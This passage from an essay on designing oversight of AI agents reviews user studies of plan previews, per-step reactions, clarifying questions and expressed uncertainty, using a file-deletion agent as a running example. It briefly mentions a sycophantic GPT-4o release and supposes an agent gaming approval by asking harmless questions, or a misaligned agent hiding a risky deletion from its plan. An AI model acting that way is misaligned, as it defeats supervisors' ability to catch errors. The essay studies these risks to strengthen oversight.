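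The EU ban on inferring employees' emotions applies whatever the employer does with the result, so using reactions only for review does not avoid it. A company in the EU could base its flags on which steps a supervisor had skipped, but not on how uneasy the supervisor looked.

Flags are also useful only if someone acts on them. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check their concern, and its other evaluations and A/B tests looked good. The people making the decision had been told of the concern, but they gave more weight to users' approval and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases because of such impressions, even when the measurements look good.

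## How can a text interface carry more corrections?

A slow "ye-es" at item six can save the budget because it comes before the agent deletes anything, takes the supervisor almost no effort and clearly refers to item six. Text cannot carry the tone, but designers can aim for the same three advantages in other ways. They can show the supervisor the work before the agent acts, make it easier to react to a single step, have the AI ask questions, or have it show where it is unsure. Experiments have found some benefit from each. Several also found that people became more confident or more accepting without getting better at spotting errors.

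### Showing the work first

Pairs in Clark and Krych's experiment worked about twice as fast when the director could see the builder's blocks. An agent can offer a similar view by presenting a plan, previewing its changes or delivering its work in small steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan before consequential work and asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. It also recommends reversible actions, such as moving files to a recycle bin, and dry runs, which show what a command would do without running it.

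Each of these methods would expose the file agent's mistake at a different point. The plan contains the rule "delete every file unopened for six months", which might prompt the supervisor to explain what "old" means. But the rule doesn't mention the budget, so a supervisor who has forgotten the audit may approve it. A dry run names the budget, but in a list of 214 files. If the agent moves one folder at a time to a recycle bin, the supervisor can notice the misunderstanding after the first folder and restore its contents.

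All three take attention. A long list is tedious to read, and small steps interrupt the supervisor repeatedly. Sorting the list by risk would help. If 200 of the files are exact duplicates and 14 exist nowhere else, the supervisor can concentrate on the 14.

People also tend to trust a plan that looks reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and planning a trip. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Depending on their group, participants could edit its plans, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79–97% trusted each flawed one, and being able to edit did not significantly improve participants' judgment.

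Editing the plan helped when it had combined two currency transactions into one step. The agent never completed both under the original plan, but did so in 10–13% of cases when people could edit it. When the plan for setting an alarm was already correct, editing reduced the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. Approving each action helped in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could check each action, so most still missed the mistake. Taking part in both stages also increased people's mental load.

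A fuller record of the agent's steps does not necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent that lists its actions. On a question about how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two. This is a reason to show the file supervisor a dry run's actual output rather than the agent's description of it.

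The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on another 12 people, who found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. In a final study, also with 12 people, a new interface set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

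Small steps help only if someone watches them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists four kinds of oversight by developers: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports that developers rarely watch agents work. Six of the ten software practitioners interviewed for the paper described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or approving plans with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

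Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, so reviewing one plan and a few risky actions is probably a better use of their attention than reviewing every command.

### Making it easier to react

Even with the plan on the screen, a supervisor with a vague doubt about item six has to put that doubt into a sentence. An interface could put three buttons beside each item: "fine", "unsure" and "no". The supervisor would still have to notice the doubt but not explain it. The button's position would also show what the doubt was about, as timing does in speech. The agent could carry out the first five items, hold the sixth and ask what the trouble is.

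Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of such brief reactions in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs*. They gave 136 people half an hour to check up to 100 descriptions of short video clips, and half the descriptions contained errors. Each person used one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely.

Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marking words. The researchers also scored feedback by how many parts of a description the person handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall, partly because it could earn extra credit for accurate added details. But its quality dropped sharply in the last quarter of the session, below that of marking or replacing words. Reviewers who check an agent's work all day may need a method that lets them give better feedback when they are tired.

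The researchers then trained two models to judge whether a description matched its clip, using each kind of feedback.

| Feedback given to the model | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

A bare yes or no produced most of the improvement. But the test set had only ten clips, so small differences in the table mean little. The models also seem to have received people's feedback along with each test description. If so, the results partly measure how well a model can use a correction supplied with the test description, rather than what it learned from earlier corrections.

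Shahriari and colleagues also had another language model expand the brief feedback into full sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when people had replaced the wrong words, but cut it from 65% to 26% when they had only answered yes or no. A "no" did not identify the error in the description, so the language model often made up a plausible reason. An agent that receives an "unsure" at item six should ask what the doubt is instead of guessing.

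Writing a comment on a single step takes more effort than pressing a button, but the comment can include the reason for the correction. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that divides an agent's plan into parts that a developer can comment on, edit or reject. Sixteen developers used it to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager, and used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to plan another.

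| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate reactions, all developers together | 54 | 83 |
| Reactions about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Reactions asking for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Approvals of a particular part | 0 | 8 |
| Ease of giving feedback on specific parts (out of 5) | 2.86 | 4.71 |
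| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

The eight approvals are the closest equivalent here to a well-timed nod, because each applied to one part of the plan. Developers gave no such approvals in ordinary plan mode. With Waypoint, they reacted about 50% more often but took more than twice as long, so each reaction took more time on average, although some of that time was spent on the agent's revisions.

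When the agents later carried out the accepted plans on their own, they followed 31 of the 33 traceable requests that developers had made in Waypoint and 11 of the 18 made in ordinary plan mode. Most of the requests they did not follow concerned testing or final checks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of requests differed. Every finished program passed the researchers' tests of required behavior. Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed after using Waypoint, but they did not do significantly better on a short quiz about the software and the plan.

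Waypoint counts any assumption that a developer does not reject as accepted, whether the developer checked it or never read it. This avoids a string of confirmations that people would click through, but it is the opposite of how Clark and Krych's builders treated silence, which they took as a "no". For deletions, a designer could reverse the rule and have the agent leave a file alone until someone approves its removal.

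### Having the AI ask

A question can draw out a doubt the supervisor has not voiced, as when the colleague across the desk asked whether anything in the folder was still in use. Language models have rarely asked such questions unprompted, but developers can design them to do so. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent checks its plan for ambiguities before carrying it out. If an unresolved choice would have real consequences, the agent asks about it before starting any work that depends on it. Under this procedure, the file agent would have to ask what "old" means before deleting anything.

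Questions can also make people check the result less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference left to the participant. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves.

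The assistant asked half the participants about two of the three preferences before answering, and answered the other half immediately. The researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, which let them control the mistakes. Each person received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The answers always matched any preference the person had just stated. Participants could accept an answer unchanged, or select parts of it and write a request to change them.

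| Measure | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
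| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who answered the assistant's questions also felt that it understood their requirements better, though they did not report trusting it more. Some of their extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant's answers matched preferences they had just given, while it chose at random for everyone else. They accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones, but were no worse at telling the two apart. The gap in acceptance between correct and wrong answers was 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without.

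When the assistant asked questions, people accepted more wrong answers, mainly on the topics it had asked about. They accepted 60% of wrong answers when the mistake concerned one of those topics and 43% when it concerned the third, close to the 39% accepted when the assistant asked no questions. They also named the mistake less often when the assistant had asked about the topic (23% against 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that a completed exchange makes a topic feel settled. Another possible reason is that an answer looks carefully considered when it reflects the person's own choice. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

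The file agent could cause the same problem. Suppose it asks whether to delete or archive old files, and the supervisor chooses archiving. The agent then proposes a storage service that takes two weeks to retrieve a file, although the auditors want the budget next week. The supervisor sees that the agent followed the choice and may not think about the deadline. An agent whose training rewards approval could learn to ask about harmless details because people check less after being asked.

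Questions could still do more good than harm, because the researchers fixed the share of wrong answers at two thirds, whereas good questions should normally reduce it. If the same acceptance rates held elsewhere, questions that prevented more than a quarter of the errors would reduce the number of wrong answers people accept. Zheng and colleagues also propose that the system run extra checks on the topics it has asked about and prompt people to compare the answer with their requirements.

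The experiment also offers some evidence about doubts people did not express. At the end, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked whether people had noticed it. For 84 of the 360 wrong answers, people said they had suspected a problem without identifying it. They had left the faulty part unchanged in 90% of those cases and had named the mistake in a request in only 1%. People may misremember suspicions once they know the answer, but if these reports are accurate, an "unsure" button could have recorded many of these doubts.

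### Having the AI show its doubt

An AI can also help its supervisor by showing what it is likely to get wrong. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people taught a robot to sort objects into three bins by showing it examples. Each time a person picked up an object, the robot indicated the bin it predicted they would choose, so they could see what it had learned incorrectly before giving the next example.

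The robot had a list of possible sorting rules and a probability for each. For an object s, it predicted the bin a with the highest value of

P(a | s) = Σ P(a | s, rule) × P(rule)

where the sum runs over all the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gives a 70% probability to "use the nearest bin" and 30% to "match the shape". If the rules point to different bins, it indicates the nearest one with 70% confidence. When the person puts the object in the other bin, the robot lowers the probability of the first rule and raises that of the second.

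Eighty-seven people taught virtual learners online, first without these predictions and then with them. The predictions helped when the learner began with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, because people gave it more examples of the rule it was getting wrong. They made no difference to an unbiased learner's performance. A third learner could not perceive shape and so could never learn one of the rules. It did worse with the predictions, but people became better at recognizing what it could not learn. Since everyone taught without predictions first, practice may have contributed to the improvements.

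The researchers then had 17 students teach a physical robot, which indicated its guess by turning its head towards a bin. Only nine realized that the movement was a prediction, and only their teaching improved. Others thought the robot was watching them or nodding. The robot also moved its head faster when it was more confident, but almost nobody noticed. Text has an advantage here because an AI can state its prediction explicitly, as in "I expect you want these 14 files deleted."

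Language models could state how sure they are, but these statements are unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models rarely hedged, apparently because they favored sounding helpful and decisive. It also describes an experiment in which models, when asked, reported an average confidence of 94% in their own explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were. Training can make a model's hedges match its uncertainty more closely.

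How a language model words its uncertainty affects how much people rely on its answers. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", can make people rely less on a model. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the opposite problem, in which people rely too much on a model that sounds too sure. But reduced reliance helps only if the model hedges more when it is wrong. If it adds "I may be mistaken" to every plan, a supervisor will either ignore the phrase or distrust good plans along with bad ones.

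A specific doubt is more useful than a vague one because the supervisor can check it. The file agent could write, "Nobody has opened the budget for eleven months, but I found no other copy and couldn't tell whether anyone needs it." Waypoint's plans similarly mark whether each assumption rests on evidence in the code, a named outside source, a planned test or nothing. Developers felt better able to judge a plan's assumptions with Waypoint than in ordinary plan mode (3.81 against 3.13 out of 5). Showing evidence may also be safer than giving arguments, since in research that Zheng and colleagues cite, explanations made people rely more on a model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

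An agent that is wrongly certain "old" means "unopened" will not report doubt, so better wording does not help. Showing its prediction still can, because the supervisor can see that the prediction is wrong.

### Combining the remedies

| Remedy | What it restores | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the work | A chance to object before the agent acts | Checking each action caught some errors for He and colleagues; a clearer display sped up error-finding but did not improve accuracy for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | The supervisor trusts a plausible plan or stops reading |
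| Easier reactions | A response tied to one step | Developers gave more feedback on behavior and tests for Felder and colleagues; yes-or-no answers were quick and useful for Shahriari and colleagues | A mark gives no reason, and silence can pass for approval |
| Questions from the AI | A prompt to put a vague doubt into words | People were more satisfied but accepted more right and wrong answers for Zheng and colleagues | The supervisor checks less, especially on topics the AI asked about |
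| Visible doubt | A sign of where the AI may be wrong | Predictions improved the teaching of a biased learner for Huang and colleagues | The AI is confident when wrong, or people misread the signal |

The remedies can make up for some of one another's weaknesses when used together. For example, the file agent could do a dry run, list the 14 files that have no other copy, and report that it cannot tell whether anyone needs the budget. The supervisor, who would have skimmed a list of 214 files, could then click "unsure" beside the budget. If the agent asked whether anyone outside the team uses it, the supervisor might remember the auditors. The duplicates would go to a recycle bin, so even a mistake that everyone missed at this stage could be reversed for a while.

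This exchange assumes that the agent is trying to do what the supervisor wants. A misaligned agent could leave the budget out of its plan and ask only about the duplicates. A separate program should therefore produce the list of changes from the file system itself, and the agent should not be able to empty the recycle bin.
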